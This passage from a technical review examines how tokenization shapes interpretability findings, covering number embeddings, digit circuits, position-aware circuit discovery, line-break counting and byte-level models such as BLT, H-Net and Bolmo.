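where $\gamma_i$ is the carry, 0 or 1, and $\gamma_0 = 0$. For 123,456,789 + 234,567,890, the last tokens add up to 1,679, so the model writes 679 and carries 1. The middle tokens and the carry make 1,024, so it writes 024 and carries 1, and the first tokens then give 358. At each position the model has to start again from zero when it passes 999, and a circle is a natural way to represent that. A number's remainder after division by 1,000 also fixes its remainder after division by 2, 5 or 10. And because these models use one table both to embed input tokens and to score output tokens, the pressure to get the outputs right shapes the embeddings directly.

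When sums never exceed 999, they never wrap around, so the same examples are correct in ordinary addition, addition modulo 1,000 and addition modulo 1,111. The training data therefore don't favour a circle of any particular size.

The derivation assumes that tokens line up from the right, as they do when all the numbers have nine digits. Tokenizers that group digits from the left would split 1,234,567 into 123/456/7, and the positions would no longer match. Fu and colleagues also trained models to add numbers written in other bases. In base 15, remainders after division by 3, 5 and 15 became readable, as the argument predicts. In base 16, even the distinction between odd and even numbers was unreadable, although a number's last digit determines it. Fu and colleagues suggest that modular structure appears only when the base splits into factors with no common divisor, as 10 splits into 2 and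 5 but 16 does not, a condition that the formula does not fully explain.

The comparison between three and nine digits is also confounded by repetition in the training data. Only about 500,000 pairs of numbers have a sum below 1,000, so the three-digit models were trained on the same examples roughly 1,000 times, while the nine-digit models had a practically unlimited supply. Such repetition encourages memorisation and could by itself produce irregular embeddings.

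Fu and colleagues trained models on six-digit addition with two tokenizers, one that splits numbers into groups of three digits and one that gives most six-digit numbers a single token. Only the first led to clean spikes and readable remainders. The task is the same in both cases, and a shortage of examples isn't the problem. But the second tokenizer needs hundreds of thousands of number tokens instead of a thousand, so each token gets far less training, which makes the effect of token size hard to separate from the effect of training per token.

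### How the two sets of experiments fit together

These results are compatible because they concern different parts of the model. Splitting long numbers gave Fu and colleagues cleaner features in the embedding table, which contains one fixed vector for 347 whatever the problem. Splitting the answer into digits left Baeumel and colleagues less to find in the residual stream at the equals sign, which changes with every problem. A model can have a very orderly embedding table and still work out only one part of the answer at a time.

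The three-digit task of Fu and colleagues is almost the same as the version with whole numbers in both the input and the output, and both groups found that training on it was unreliable. Both also attribute the effect to the output. Fu and colleagues changed input and output together, so their experiment alone can't show which is responsible, but their argument about wrapping around at 1,000 concerns the tokens that the model has to predict. An easy test of the two accounts would be to train a probe at the equals sign in a model that adds nine-digit numbers. If both accounts are right, the probe should find all three digits of the first output token, but much less about the six digits after it.

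### Digit circuits in large models

If outputting a number whole forces a model to compute several digits at once, a large model with three-digit tokens should have machinery for each digit. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (*Modular Arithmetic*, 2025) searched the middle and later layers of Llama 3 and OLMo 2 for neurons whose activation depends on the digits in one column. For example, 157 + 431, 237 + 361 and 767 + 211 all have 7 + 1 in the units column, so a units neuron should respond similarly to all three.

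They then swapped the activations of one group of neurons between two problems. The model normally answers 578 to 347 + 231. When the researchers gave its units neurons the activations from 261 + 512, which equals 773, it answered 573, with only the last digit changed. The share of additions in which such a swap changed the model's answer to exactly the expected number was:

| Model | Units (%) | Tens (%) | Hundreds (%) |
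|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 51 | 33 | 68.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 24 | 15 | 33.5 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 44 | 54 | 51.5 |

These rates are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers report each group at the selection threshold that worked best, and none of these problems involved a carry. The groups are also large, and in Llama 3 8B an average of about 60 percent of the neurons in a layer belonged to one of the groups. Still, the swaps rarely changed the wrong digit, which is good evidence that the model handles the columns largely separately even though it reads and writes each number as one token.

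It is less clear how this compares with models that use digit tokens. *Modular Arithmetic* reports in its abstract that digit-specific circuits appear under both kinds of tokenization, and Gemma 2 9B, which uses digit tokens, showed them. In the later work on output tokens, Baeumel and colleagues describe the same findings as three pathways in models with three-digit tokens and only one in models with digit tokens. The two descriptions are compatible if a digit-token model runs one pathway at a time, for whichever digit comes next. But these models differ in more than their tokenizers, so comparing them can't settle the question.

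Models can represent the rough size of a number whether the tokenizer keeps the number whole or splits it. Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, measured the distances between the vectors for 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000. Llama 3 has a single token for 25 of them, while Mistral splits all 26. In both models, the distance between two numbers' vectors followed the numbers' ratio more closely than their difference, so 10 and 20 are about as far apart as 100 and 200. A researcher who only wants to read a number's rough size from its vector may therefore not need to worry much about the tokenizer.

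### Reading a long number from its last token

Numbers above 999 span several tokens in all of these models, so, as with split words, the last token's vector may or may not represent the whole number. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, tested this with numbers of two to six tokens in ordinary English text. Their probe fits sine waves, to match how models represent numbers. In the smallest Llama 3 model, it read the preceding token from the last token's vector with 99 percent accuracy. Accuracy fell quickly for numbers longer than three tokens and was close to zero for the token five places back.

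The results depended heavily on the tool. The tuned lens, a general-purpose method that translates a vector into predictions about tokens, recovered at most about half of the preceding number tokens and none from more than two places back. Someone who used only this method would conclude that the model hardly combines the parts of a number.

Fu and colleagues also probed last tokens, for numbers up to 999,999. In seven pretrained models, the probes recovered the remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly. This shows little about whether models combine tokens, because those remainders depend only on the final digit, which is always in the last token. The remainder after division by 7 depends on every digit, and the probes did no better than chance on it. That isn't evidence of a failure to combine tokens, because most of these models didn't represent remainders by 7 for single-token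 numbers either. The 99 percent figure from Štefánik and colleagues is more informative about whether models combine tokens.

They also found that number-token embeddings have the same dominant wave frequencies in every model they compared, from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families. All of these models have a single token for each number from 0 to 999, so the agreement doesn't show that models that tokenize each digit separately would share those frequencies.

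### Giving every number a single token

Some researchers have tried to avoid the problem by designing number tokens on purpose. Dutulescu and colleagues keep the ordinary tokens and put an extra one in front of each number, with an embedding computed from the number's value. In their tests, this improved arithmetic. More radical schemes replace the digits altogether, so that any number, however long, takes up one position. Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, compare three of them:

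- **xVal** multiplies one learned vector by the value of the number. To keep the vector's length manageable, it has to squeeze all values into the range from −5 to 5, which leaves little precision.
- **FoNE** gives each decimal place its own circle, much like the waves that models learn by themselves. Adding two numbers then means adding angles, and there is no need to carry. Multiplication has no such shortcut, so the network must first recover the digits, multiply them and convert the result back.
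- **BitTokens**, the scheme that Kreitner and colleagues propose, uses the 64 bits with which computers normally store a decimal number. Each bit has its own place in the vector, followed by the bits of the number's reciprocal to help with division.

Kreitner and colleagues trained small GPT-2-style models on text and arithmetic with each scheme. Models using BitTokens were nearly perfect at comparison, addition, multiplication and division. Those using FoNE learned addition but had difficulty with multiplication and division, and those using xVal did poorly throughout. Of the two ordinary tokenizations, single-digit tokens consistently gave better results than three-digit tokens.

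BitTokens also shows that a large output token can have a fine-grained training signal. The model predicts all 64 bits at one position, but each bit has its own loss, so the model gets partial credit, unlike the whole-number models of Baeumel and colleagues. A linear layer reads the bits from the final vector, as a linear probe would, so the answer is easy to read at the last layer by design. This doesn't guarantee that earlier layers are any easier to understand.

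Models using ordinary tokens did better than single-token models on one task, averaging a list of numbers. A model that writes its answer in several tokens can use several passes through its layers and build on what it has already written, whereas a single-token model has to finish the calculation in one pass.

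## How token boundaries affect the tracing of circuits

Most circuit studies use prompts in which every important word is a single token, because activation patching needs two runs whose positions line up and the score usually depends on a single next token. A name that the tokenizer splits complicates both the alignment and the scoring.

### Why names and answers are usually single tokens

Suppose a researcher studies the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". For the second run, the researcher replaces "Mary" with "Nadia", which the tokenizer splits into Nad/ia (an illustrative split). Some of the positions now look like this:

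| Position | Prompt with "Mary" | Prompt with "Nadia" |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Mary | Nad |
| 3 | and | ia |
| 4 | John | and |
| 10 | John | , |
| 14 | to | drink |
| 15 | – | to |

Every token after the name is one position later in the second run. If the researcher copies the activation at position 14 from the first run into the second, the vector for the final "to", where the model predicts the name, replaces the vector for "drink". Shifting the positions by one fixes this, but "Mary" still has one vector and "Nadia" has two. GPT-2 uses learned position vectors, so a shifted activation also carries the wrong position information.

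The usual score, the logit difference, has a similar problem. For "Nadia", the next token is only "Nad", which could also begin "Nadine". If the two candidates were Nadia and Nadine, the difference would be zero whatever the model had worked out. The probability of the whole name is

$$P(\text{Nad}) \times P(\text{ia} \mid \text{Nad}),$$

and the second factor requires another run, with "Nad" added to the prompt. A circuit that explains this product combines choosing the name with spelling it.

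The 2022 study that introduced this task avoided both problems. According to *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025), the 2022 researchers picked five single-token roles by hand: the name to predict, the first mention of the other name, the token after that mention, the second mention of the other name, and the last token of the prompt. Every template contained all five roles, which were enough to build a faithful circuit.

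"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" (Meng et al., 2022) examined how GPT models recall facts about subjects that often have several tokens. It added random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens instead of swapping in another subject, so the original and noised runs had the same tokens in the same positions. Meng et al. could then average the results by role, for example over the last token of every subject, which is also where models assemble split words. This method keeps input positions aligned between runs, but it doesn't solve the problem of scoring answers that have several tokens.

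Sometimes the tokenizer makes a model unusable for studying a task. In another standard task, a model completes "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with two digits that make a later year. GPT-2 Small succeeds every time on Haklay and colleagues' prompts, while Llama 3 8B always fails, producing spaces instead of digits. Llama's tokenizer splits a four-digit year into a three-digit token and a one-digit token, so the model has presumably never seen the token "17" followed by two more digits. Its score of zero therefore doesn't measure whether it can compare years.

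### Circuits over spans of tokens

Automatic methods for finding circuits often avoid the alignment problem by ignoring positions and giving each connection between two components, called an edge, one score for the whole prompt. Haklay and colleagues show that this causes two kinds of error. If an edge scores +100 at one position and −100 at another, the scores cancel and the edge appears useless. An edge with a small effect at many positions can also outrank one with a large effect at a single position. For the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 Small, they ranked the edges with and without cancellation, and the two lists of the top 1 percent differed in 17.1 percent of their entries. Repeating one ranking on different subsets of the data changed only 3.9 percent of the entries.

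Their method scores every edge separately at each position and includes the edges that attention creates between positions. Patching each edge in turn would take too many runs, so they estimate its effect as

$$g(e) \approx (z_u^* - z_u)^\top \nabla_v M.$$

Here $z_u$ is the output of the sending component $u$ in the normal run, and $z_u^*$ is its output in the altered run. The gradient $\nabla_v M$ measures how sensitive the score $M$ is to the input of the receiving component $v$. An edge matters if the altered prompt changes what it carries and the score is sensitive to that change.

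To combine prompts of different lengths, Haklay and colleagues divide each one into labelled spans. In a prompt about how long an event lasted, "war" and "Black Plague" both fill the span "subject", although they have different numbers of words. "Mary" and "Nad/ia", which is split into two tokens, could also share a span. The method adds up the scores of all token-level edges between two spans, averages the totals over the prompts, and searches for a circuit in which each span counts as one position. To test the circuit, it converts each edge back into the corresponding edges between tokens.

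A circuit's faithfulness here is how often its most likely next token matches the full model's. On the year task, the position-aware circuits were as faithful as ordinary ones with orders of magnitude fewer edges. At high faithfulness, they were also much smaller on the name task, in both GPT-2 Small and Llama 3 8B, and on a test of gender bias in Llama.

Merging tokens into one span can hide a division that the circuit uses. For the year task, a language model wrote a span definition that put all four digits of the starting year into one span. The small circuits found with it were less faithful than those found with the human-written definition, which separated the first two digits from the last two. When the researchers also told the language model which tokens most affected GPT-2's output, it separated the digits the same way, and the difference in faithfulness disappeared.

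Signed scores can still cancel when they are added up, though only within a span, and the total doesn't show which piece of a split name is responsible for the effect. The spans must also come in the same order in every prompt, so "Mary and John" and "John and Mary" need separate datasets. The results show that position-aware circuits can handle phrases of different lengths, but the important names and professions were single tokens, so the experiments didn't test words that the tokenizer has split.

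### How much larger the graph gets with finer tokens

The computation graph has one set of nodes per position, so its size depends on the tokenizer. If a token covers 4.5 bytes on average, a byte-level model has 4.5 times as many nodes for the same text, and $4.5^2 \approx 20$ times as many pairs of positions between which attention can move information.

The total number of edges grows by less than 20 times for short prompts, because most edges connect components at a single position. In Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, a GPT-2 circuit of 1,158 edges contains 3.56 percent of all the edges in a graph without positions, which implies a total of about 32,500. In a position-aware graph, every position has its own copy of these, and each of GPT-2 Small's 144 attention heads adds three edges (for the query, key and value) per pair of positions. With $n$ positions,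 the total is roughly

$$E(n) \approx 32{,}500\,n + 432\,\frac{n(n+1)}{2}.$$

For 16 tokens this gives 579,000 edges, close to the average of 593,000 that Haklay and colleagues report for the name task. A byte-level model of the same shape would compare as follows:

| | 16 word pieces | 72 bytes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions | 16 | 72 | 4.5 |
| Position pairs, including each position with itself | 136 | 2,628 | 19.3 |
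| Edges (approximate) | 579,000 | 3,475,000 | 6.0 |

For a text of 1,000 tokens, the ratio of edges would be about 18, because the pairs of positions then dominate.

These are the sizes of the graphs before pruning, and a researcher only has to read what remains afterwards. Once a byte-level model has combined the letters of "store" at the position of the last letter, the earlier letters may not matter for the task, and pruning could remove most of their edges. Grouping the bytes of each word into a span would also reduce the number of positions. But the byte-level circuit needs extra edges to build "Mary" from four letters, whereas a subword model looks up the whole name in its embedding table. The byte-level model also has an easier task, because it only has to choose between "M" and "J" at the end of the prompt, and this alone could make its circuit smaller.

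We can't calculate which of these effects is larger. Measuring them would require pruning matched models on the same tasks, and even then the result might not be clear-cut. Chen and colleagues searched for a second circuit for the name task while penalising any overlap with the first. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared only 96, yet both chose the right name every time. The researchers also found a circuit of three edges, and they could remove any one of the three and still find another good circuit. Researchers comparing tokenizers should therefore run the search many times on each model, because a single small circuit may reflect the search more than the tokenizer.

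### Attribution graphs and answers of several tokens

Attribution graphs trace features instead of whole components. A transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, replaces each MLP with a sum of a few active features, so researchers can trace how much each feature contributes to later ones. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye et al., 2026) points out that such a graph normally explains the logit of one particular next token, and calls this the "token bottleneck".

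When a word in the prompt is split into several tokens, these graphs have a separate group of features at each token. The whole word appears as a node only if some feature represents it, most likely at the last token. An answer of several tokens needs a graph for each token. For "Nadia", one graph would explain why the model outputs "Nad", and another would explain why it outputs "ia" once "Nad" is in the prompt. The first would contain most of the reasons for choosing Nadia, and the second might show little more than how the model finishes a name.

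Palit and colleagues avoid the bottleneck by explaining a probe's score instead of a logit. In Gemma-2-2B, removing the features found only in the toxicity probe's graph lowered the probe's score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next token. Removing the features found only in the logit's graph changed the next token every time but lowered the score by just 0.7. The separation was less clear for truthfulness, and in Llama-3.2-1B, removing the features specific to the truthfulness probe had almost no effect on its score.

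The same technique could explain how a model represents a name split across tokens, using a probe for the whole name as the target. Palit and colleagues tested only toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness, so this application is untested. The explanation would also depend on how faithfully the transcoder reproduces the model's computation. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* uses a toy model with a known mechanism to show that transcoders spanning several layers can replace a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step shortcuts. If this also happens in language models, a model that assembles a word gradually could appear to look it up in a single step.

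### How a model counts characters to break a line

Token lengths can also be part of what a circuit has to compute. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku continues text with a fixed line width. For example, they wrapped the Gettysburg Address at 40 characters, so the first line is "Four score and seven years ago our", which has 34 characters. Adding a space and the next word, "fathers", would bring the line to 42, so the model should predict a line break.

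The input contains only token numbers, not token lengths, so the model has to keep a running count of characters. Attention heads in the first layer attend to the last line break for different numbers of tokens, so their combined output indicates roughly how many tokens the line contains. They multiply this by the average token length, about four characters, and correct for tokens that are longer or shorter than average. If the first line has one token per word, its seven tokens give an estimate of 28, and the correction has to add the other six characters. Five heads in the first layer account for 93 percent of the variation in the true count, and 11 heads in the first two layers account for 97 percent.

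Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's layer 2 vectors for each character count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages lie on a winding curve, somewhat like a helix, which mostly fits into six dimensions. A straight line would have to be very long to keep 150 counts apart, and giving each count its own direction would take up too much of the residual stream. The curve is a compromise in which nearby counts have similar vectors. Ten dictionary features divide it into overlapping ranges, such as 35 to 55 characters and 45 to 65, and the ranges widen as the count increases.

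A curve also lets the model compare two counts. The model represents the line width on a similar curve, and certain attention heads rotate one curve relative to the other so that the match is strongest when the current count is slightly below the width. A single head can't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, so the model combines about three heads with different offsets. Later layers represent the remaining space and the next token's length in nearly perpendicular directions. A flat boundary between "fits" and "doesn't fit" then separates most cases, with an AUROC of 0.91.

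Interventions support this account. When the researchers changed the count only within the six-dimensional space, the model moved its line breaks. They also found that some counting heads respond to "@@", which marks positions in records of code changes. Inserting "@@" into ordinary prose diverted the heads' attention and made the model worse at predicting line breaks.

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) found similar curves in several open models, though in later layers than in Claude. Some tokenizers merge a line break with spaces or other characters, so T-Tech counted a prediction as correct if the predicted token contained a line break. By this measure, the 410-million-parameter Pythia model placed 63.8 percent of line breaks correctly, compared with 19.7 percent for the much larger GPT-2 XL. T-Tech attributes the difference mainly to training data. The models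 also have different tokenizers, but the comparison doesn't isolate the tokenizers' effect, if any.

A byte-level model would not need the correction for token length, because each character in plain English text takes one position, although "é" would take two. The model would still need to distinguish up to 150 character counts and compare them with the line width, so it might well learn a similar curve. Deciding whether the next word fits on the line could be harder. A subword model about to write "aluminum" can use the length of one predicted token, while a byte-level model has to estimate the length of the whole word before writing its first letter. Subword models face the same problem when the next word has several tokens, a case that Gurnee and colleagues didn't study.

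### Weight-sparse transformers

Training can also make circuits smaller. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models in which most weights are zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron has few connections. For each of 20 tasks in Python code, they searched for the smallest set of nodes that could still do the task with every other node frozen at its average activation. At a similar loss on the training text, the sparse model's circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges as a dense model's.

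One circuit with just 12 nodes and 9 edges chooses the quotation mark that closes a string. In the first layer, one neuron detects an opening quote and another distinguishes single from double quotes. A later attention head finds the position of the opening quote and copies its type to the end of the string, where the model predicts the matching mark.

This circuit depends on the tokenizer. The models use byte-pair encoding with a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, built from the Python training text. Gao and colleagues defined the task with an opening bracket and quote, `("` or `('`, because these always form a single token, while the tokenizer may merge a lone quote with neighboring characters. In a byte-level model, the bracket and the quote would be separate inputs. A quote alone can open or close a string, so the model would probably need an extra step to determine which it does.

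The small vocabulary also lets Gao and colleagues add a table that adjusts the score of every possible next token based only on the current token, so the sparse weights don't have to encode common token pairs. The table has about 4.2 million entries with 2,048 tokens, but would need 2.5 billion with GPT-2's vocabulary.

These choices probably make the circuits smaller in absolute terms. They are less likely to explain the 16-fold difference between the dense and sparse models, because both perform the same tasks with the same single-token answers. Gao and colleagues did not vary the tokenizer, so weight sparsity might help more or less with finer tokens. Their measure would suit a test of this because it keeps or removes a node at all positions at once, so a longer sequence doesn't automatically produce a larger circuit. However, the measure also doesn't show any work that the model repeats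 at each byte.

Other evidence suggests that training with sparse weights helps beyond these 20 tasks. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) set one weight at a time to zero, had a language model describe the contexts in which this mattered, and tested the description on new text. The descriptions passed for about 15 percent of the nonzero weights in Gao and colleagues' model. In two models with the same architecture trained on short stories, they passed for 9.6 percent of the weights in the sparse model and 1.5 percent in the dense one. This pair is the better comparison because the first model's training on code and its small vocabulary could also have made its weights easier to describe.

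Removing weights after training doesn't have the same benefit. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) found larger circuits in vision transformers after pruning. In the same study, quadrupling the penalty on circuit size shrank the unpruned model's circuits from 20.6 to 7.5 percent of the nodes, so a comparison of tokenizers would also need to use the same penalty throughout or test several.

### Whether the small circuits are faithful

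The post *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (February 2026) reports replicating the main results of Gao and colleagues but presents evidence that the circuits don't match the model's real computations. This is a serious possibility because the search rewards a set of nodes for doing the task well and rescales the circuit's final scores to improve the result. It could therefore find a set of nodes that solves the task differently from the full model.

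Gao and colleagues acknowledge that freezing a node at its average is a weaker test than replacing its activation with values from unrelated text, and they found that many fewer circuits would pass the stricter test. They also show that deleting a circuit's nodes from the full model badly damages the model's performance. This shows that the nodes are necessary for the task, but it doesn't prove that the explanation of what they do is right.

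One circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It estimates how deeply the lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding tokens. If this is right, an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment should make the model close a simple list with two brackets, and a very long nested list should dilute the average until the model writes only one. Both errors occurred, the second in the unpruned model, and long lists also caused this error in dense models of similar ability. Because the dilution depends on the number of tokens, a tokenizer that splits the same list into more tokens could change when the model fails.

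## What byte-level models show

A subword model looks up many words whole in its embedding table. A byte-level model starts from single bytes, so researchers can use it to test whether networks form word-like units without a tokenizer.

Byte-level models come in two designs. A plain byte transformer runs every layer at every byte. A grouping model pools neighbouring bytes into one vector inside the network and runs most of its layers once per group. Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bolmo* that even a plain byte model has a tokenizer of sorts, because UTF-8 encodes all text with a vocabulary of 256 symbols.

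### How grouping models work

Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues (2024), in *Byte Latent Transformer*, describe a grouping model called BLT, developed mainly at Meta. It processes text in four steps:

1. The local encoder, a small transformer, gives each byte a vector. It starts from a table with 256 rows and adds hash embeddings for the runs of three to eight bytes that end at that position. Each byte can then attend to a limited number of earlier bytes.
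2. A boundary rule divides the bytes into groups, and an attention step pools the byte vectors in each group into a single vector.
3. The global model, a large transformer, runs once per group. It does most of the computation, and attention here moves information between groups.
4. The local decoder, another small transformer, combines the group vectors with the byte vectors from the local encoder and predicts the text one byte at a time.

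H-Net, from Hwang, Wang and Gu (2025), in *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling*, follows the same plan, as does Bolmo, the model that Minixhofer and colleagues built. Their local parts consist mainly of recurrent layers, which carry a summary of the text from each byte to the next. The three models differ mostly in how they form groups:

| | BLT | H-Net | Bolmo |
|---|---|---|---|
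| Places a boundary where | the next byte is hard to predict | neighbouring byte vectors differ | the current and next byte vectors differ |
| Gets its boundaries from | a separate small language model | its own training, with a target rate | a subword tokenizer |
| Represents a group by | pooling its byte vectors | the vector at the boundary byte | the vector at the last byte |

The last row affects which text a researcher should use to label features. H-Net tends to place boundaries at spaces, and the vector at a space should mainly summarise the word before it. Someone who labelled features by the byte at each position would mostly see spaces instead of the words being summarised.

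Studying only the global model can also miss information about spelling. In all three designs, the local encoder passes byte vectors directly to the local decoder, so this information can bypass the global model completely.

### How each model places its boundaries

BLT's small language model assigns a probability to each of the 256 possible values of the next byte. The entropy of these probabilities measures how uncertain the prediction is:

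$$H(x_i) = -\sum_{v=0}^{255} p(x_i = v \mid x_{<i})\,\log_2 p(x_i = v \mid x_{<i}).$$

Byte $i$ starts a new group if the entropy $H(x_i)$ exceeds a fixed threshold. For example, the threshold might be 1.5 bits. If 16 values are equally likely for a byte, the entropy is 4 bits, so the byte starts a new group. If one value has a probability of 98 percent and another has 2 percent, the entropy is 0.14 bits, so the byte continues the current group. Pagnoni and colleagues also tried a rule that starts a group when the entropy rises sharply from one byte to the next.

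A sentence that describes Game of Thrones as "a fantasy epic by George R.R. Martin" illustrates the threshold. The entropy is high at "G" and "e", then stays low to the end of the name, so "G" forms a group by itself and "eorge R.R. Martin" forms another. The second group has 17 bytes, including two spaces.

Groups like these make the usual interpretability tools harder to use. If an autoencoder had 50 active entries for each of the two groups, it would have 50 per byte for the first and about 3 per byte for the second, so an average L0 per byte would hide a lot of variation. The boundaries also depend on context. Without the mention of Game of Thrones, the author's name would be harder to predict, and the model might split it into more groups. A researcher who changes one word of a prompt for activation patching could therefore shift the boundaries after it, even if the replacement has the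 same number of bytes. Because BLT has no fixed list of possible groups, researchers also couldn't build the kind of lookup table that Dooms and Wilhelm used, with one row per token.

H-Net learns its boundaries along with everything else. It multiplies the encoder's vector at byte $t$ by one learned matrix to get $q_t$, and the vector at the previous byte by another to get $k_{t-1}$. The boundary score is

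$$p_t = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 - \cos(q_t, k_{t-1})\big),$$

and the model starts a new group when the score is at least 0.5. A cosine similarity of 0.8 gives a score of 0.1 and no boundary, while −0.4 gives 0.7 and a boundary.

A yes-or-no decision is hard to train by small adjustments, so H-Net blends the global model's outputs according to these scores. If a boundary has a score of 0.6, the local decoder receives 60 percent of the new group's vector and 40 percent of the running blend from earlier groups. A feature in the blended vector may therefore come from an earlier group when the boundary is uncertain.

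H-Net also has a training penalty that pushes it towards a target number of bytes per group, so its designers strongly influence how often it splits the text, although the model determines where. Without this penalty, it might keep nearly every byte separate or merge far too many. With a target of six, one version settled at 4.8 bytes per group.

### Bolmo and the next byte

Minixhofer and colleagues built Bolmo from Olmo 3 7B, an already trained subword model. They kept its main layers as the global model and trained new local parts around them. The boundary predictor learned to copy the original tokenizer's boundaries.

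To split words sensibly, Bolmo's predictor needs to look ahead. A sensible split of "flowerbed" is flower/bed, but a predictor with access only to the bytes up to "flower" can't tell whether "s" or "bed" comes next. It would have to cut after "flower" every time, even in "flowers", or wait for the "b" and produce "flowerb". Bolmo's predictor compares the vector at the current byte with the vector at the next one, so it can cut after "flower" only when a "b" follows.

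When Bolmo generates text, it can't use the next byte to place a group boundary because that byte doesn't exist yet. Its output vocabulary therefore has two versions of every byte, one of which also ends the group, so each step predicts both a byte and whether a boundary follows it.

With one byte of lookahead, the predictor matched the tokenizer's decisions more than 99 percent of the time, but that doesn't mean one byte is enough for every kind of boundary. *The Right Byte First* (Kim, 2026) gives an example from Devanagari, the script used for Hindi. One vowel sign belongs to the written character before it, while the letter "ma" starts a new character. Both begin with the same byte in UTF-8, so a predictor given only that byte can't tell them apart.

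Kim trained small predictors to find the boundaries between written characters in 17 languages. With one byte of lookahead, their average error was 8.76 percent in UTF-8 and 0.06 percent in an encoding that puts the more informative byte first. Reversing the bytes in that encoding raised the error to 8.62 percent. The units a byte-level model can recognise evidently depend on details of the encoding as well as the language.

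### Units in a plain byte transformer

A plain byte transformer has no boundary rule, so any units must form during training. Wang and colleagues looked for such units in the 28-layer byte-level model with a billion parameters from *Byte Language Models*. They had it copy strings of six five-letter words, such as "quiet birds cross ocean waves daily", with the spaces removed. For each byte of the copy, they recorded which bytes of the original the model attended to.

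In the middle layers, attention clustered at a few positions near the ends of words, and several bytes in a row attended to the same position. If the model copied letter by letter, its attention would instead move along the original text one byte at a time. The clustering also appeared when spaces, semicolons, vertical bars or "and" separated the words.

A word's last letter is the first position where a left-to-right model has received the whole word. Subword models combine the pieces of a split word at its last piece for the same reason, so the two kinds of model may use similar strategies. The evidence is limited, because Wang and colleagues averaged the attention over only ten strings, and all the words had the same length, so word endings always fell at the same positions. Words of different lengths would have better tested whether the model follows words or just a regular spacing. Attention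 maps also don't show what information is stored at a position.

The second test was their experiment with averaged vectors. A separate byte-level model with 200 million parameters measured how hard each byte of the prompt was to predict. Roughly the hardest quarter of the bytes became the starts of spans, so a span contained about four bytes. The researchers averaged the vectors in each span, ran a block of layers on the averages, and added the resulting changes back to the individual bytes:

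$$\hat{h}_i = h_i + \Delta_{j(i)}.$$

Here $h_i$ is the vector at byte $i$ before the block, and $\Delta_{j(i)}$ is the change the block made to the average for the latest span completed by that point.

Performance began to recover when the block started around layer 17. Layers 21 to 27 could run on averages with little loss on tasks that included spelling, general knowledge and questions about images. These seven layers can therefore process the prompt with one shared update for several bytes.

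The averaging result doesn't show that the model has word-like units at these places. The spans came from the small model rather than from the attention maps in the copying test, so the two experiments may concern different positions. Wang and colleagues also report no comparison with randomly placed spans of similar length. If those worked equally well, the late layers might simply tolerate averaging over any nearby bytes. The subword model's poor results don't replace this comparison, because that model wasn't trained on averaged vectors. The averaging also preserved much detail, since every byte kept its own vector and each newly generated byte remained separate.

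The model is also less plain than its name suggests, because some of the local pooling is built into its design. Three in four of its layers use a recurrent mechanism instead of ordinary attention, with a filter that mixes 16 neighbouring bytes, and its hash embeddings add to the pooling. The copying test is still good evidence that a model without explicit boundaries can learn to collect information near the ends of words, at least when its design helps it combine nearby bytes.

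Adding explicit groups of bytes changes surprisingly little about how many are easy to predict. Wang and colleagues found that the share of bytes with almost no loss was 23.3 percent for the plain model, 25.7 percent for BLT and 22.5 percent for one version of H-Net.

### Whether learned groups are words

Hwang and colleagues describe H-Net's groups as meaningful units discovered without supervision. They support this with pictures of where the model cuts sample passages. A version with one level of grouping cuts mostly at spaces. In a version with two levels, the first level also cuts after the opening letters of words, and the second often joins words that belong together, like "the backbone" and "such as". When the researchers removed the spaces, H-Net often still cut between words.

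These pictures are suggestive, but they have no baseline. Any method that cuts English text every five bytes or so will sometimes hit the edge of a word. A fair test counts how often the boundaries match real units and compares that with the count for random boundaries placed at the same rate.

The model card *H-Net dynamic-chunking pilot models* reports such a test, with negative results. It accompanies 31 small H-Nets of 22.5 million parameters, trained for 6,000 steps with three random seeds for nearly every setting. Their boundaries matched morphemes (meaningful word parts such as "un" and "ing") no better than random boundaries did. Another test measured whether knowing the true word and morpheme boundaries helps predict where the model will cut. Adding these boundaries to a predictor that already had other, computational information improved its AUROC by at most 0.001 in each of nine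 languages.

The card also describes an activation patching test of whether each group has a separate function. If it did, patching a stretch of text that lines up with a group should have a different effect from patching one that doesn't. The effect of alignment was not more than two standard deviations above zero, measured across seeds, in any of 28 comparisons. Removing the whole group pathway raised the loss by 0.34 nats per byte, or about 0.49 bits. The card concludes that the information is spread across groups.

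These tests have controls that the pictures lack, but the models are tiny. The larger H-Nets of Hwang and colleagues have up to 1.6 billion parameters, about 70 times as many as these. According to the card, the global model improves the small models' predictions by only about 0.07 bits per byte, so there may not be much function to find in any group.

Longer training might also have changed the boundaries, because in all 36 combinations of language and seed they settled later than the model's predictions improved. Three seeds give only a rough estimate of the variation between runs. The findings are also hard to check because they come from a model card, which summarises results without explaining the methods in full. They are a good reason to doubt that learned groups are linguistic units, but weak evidence about what large models do.

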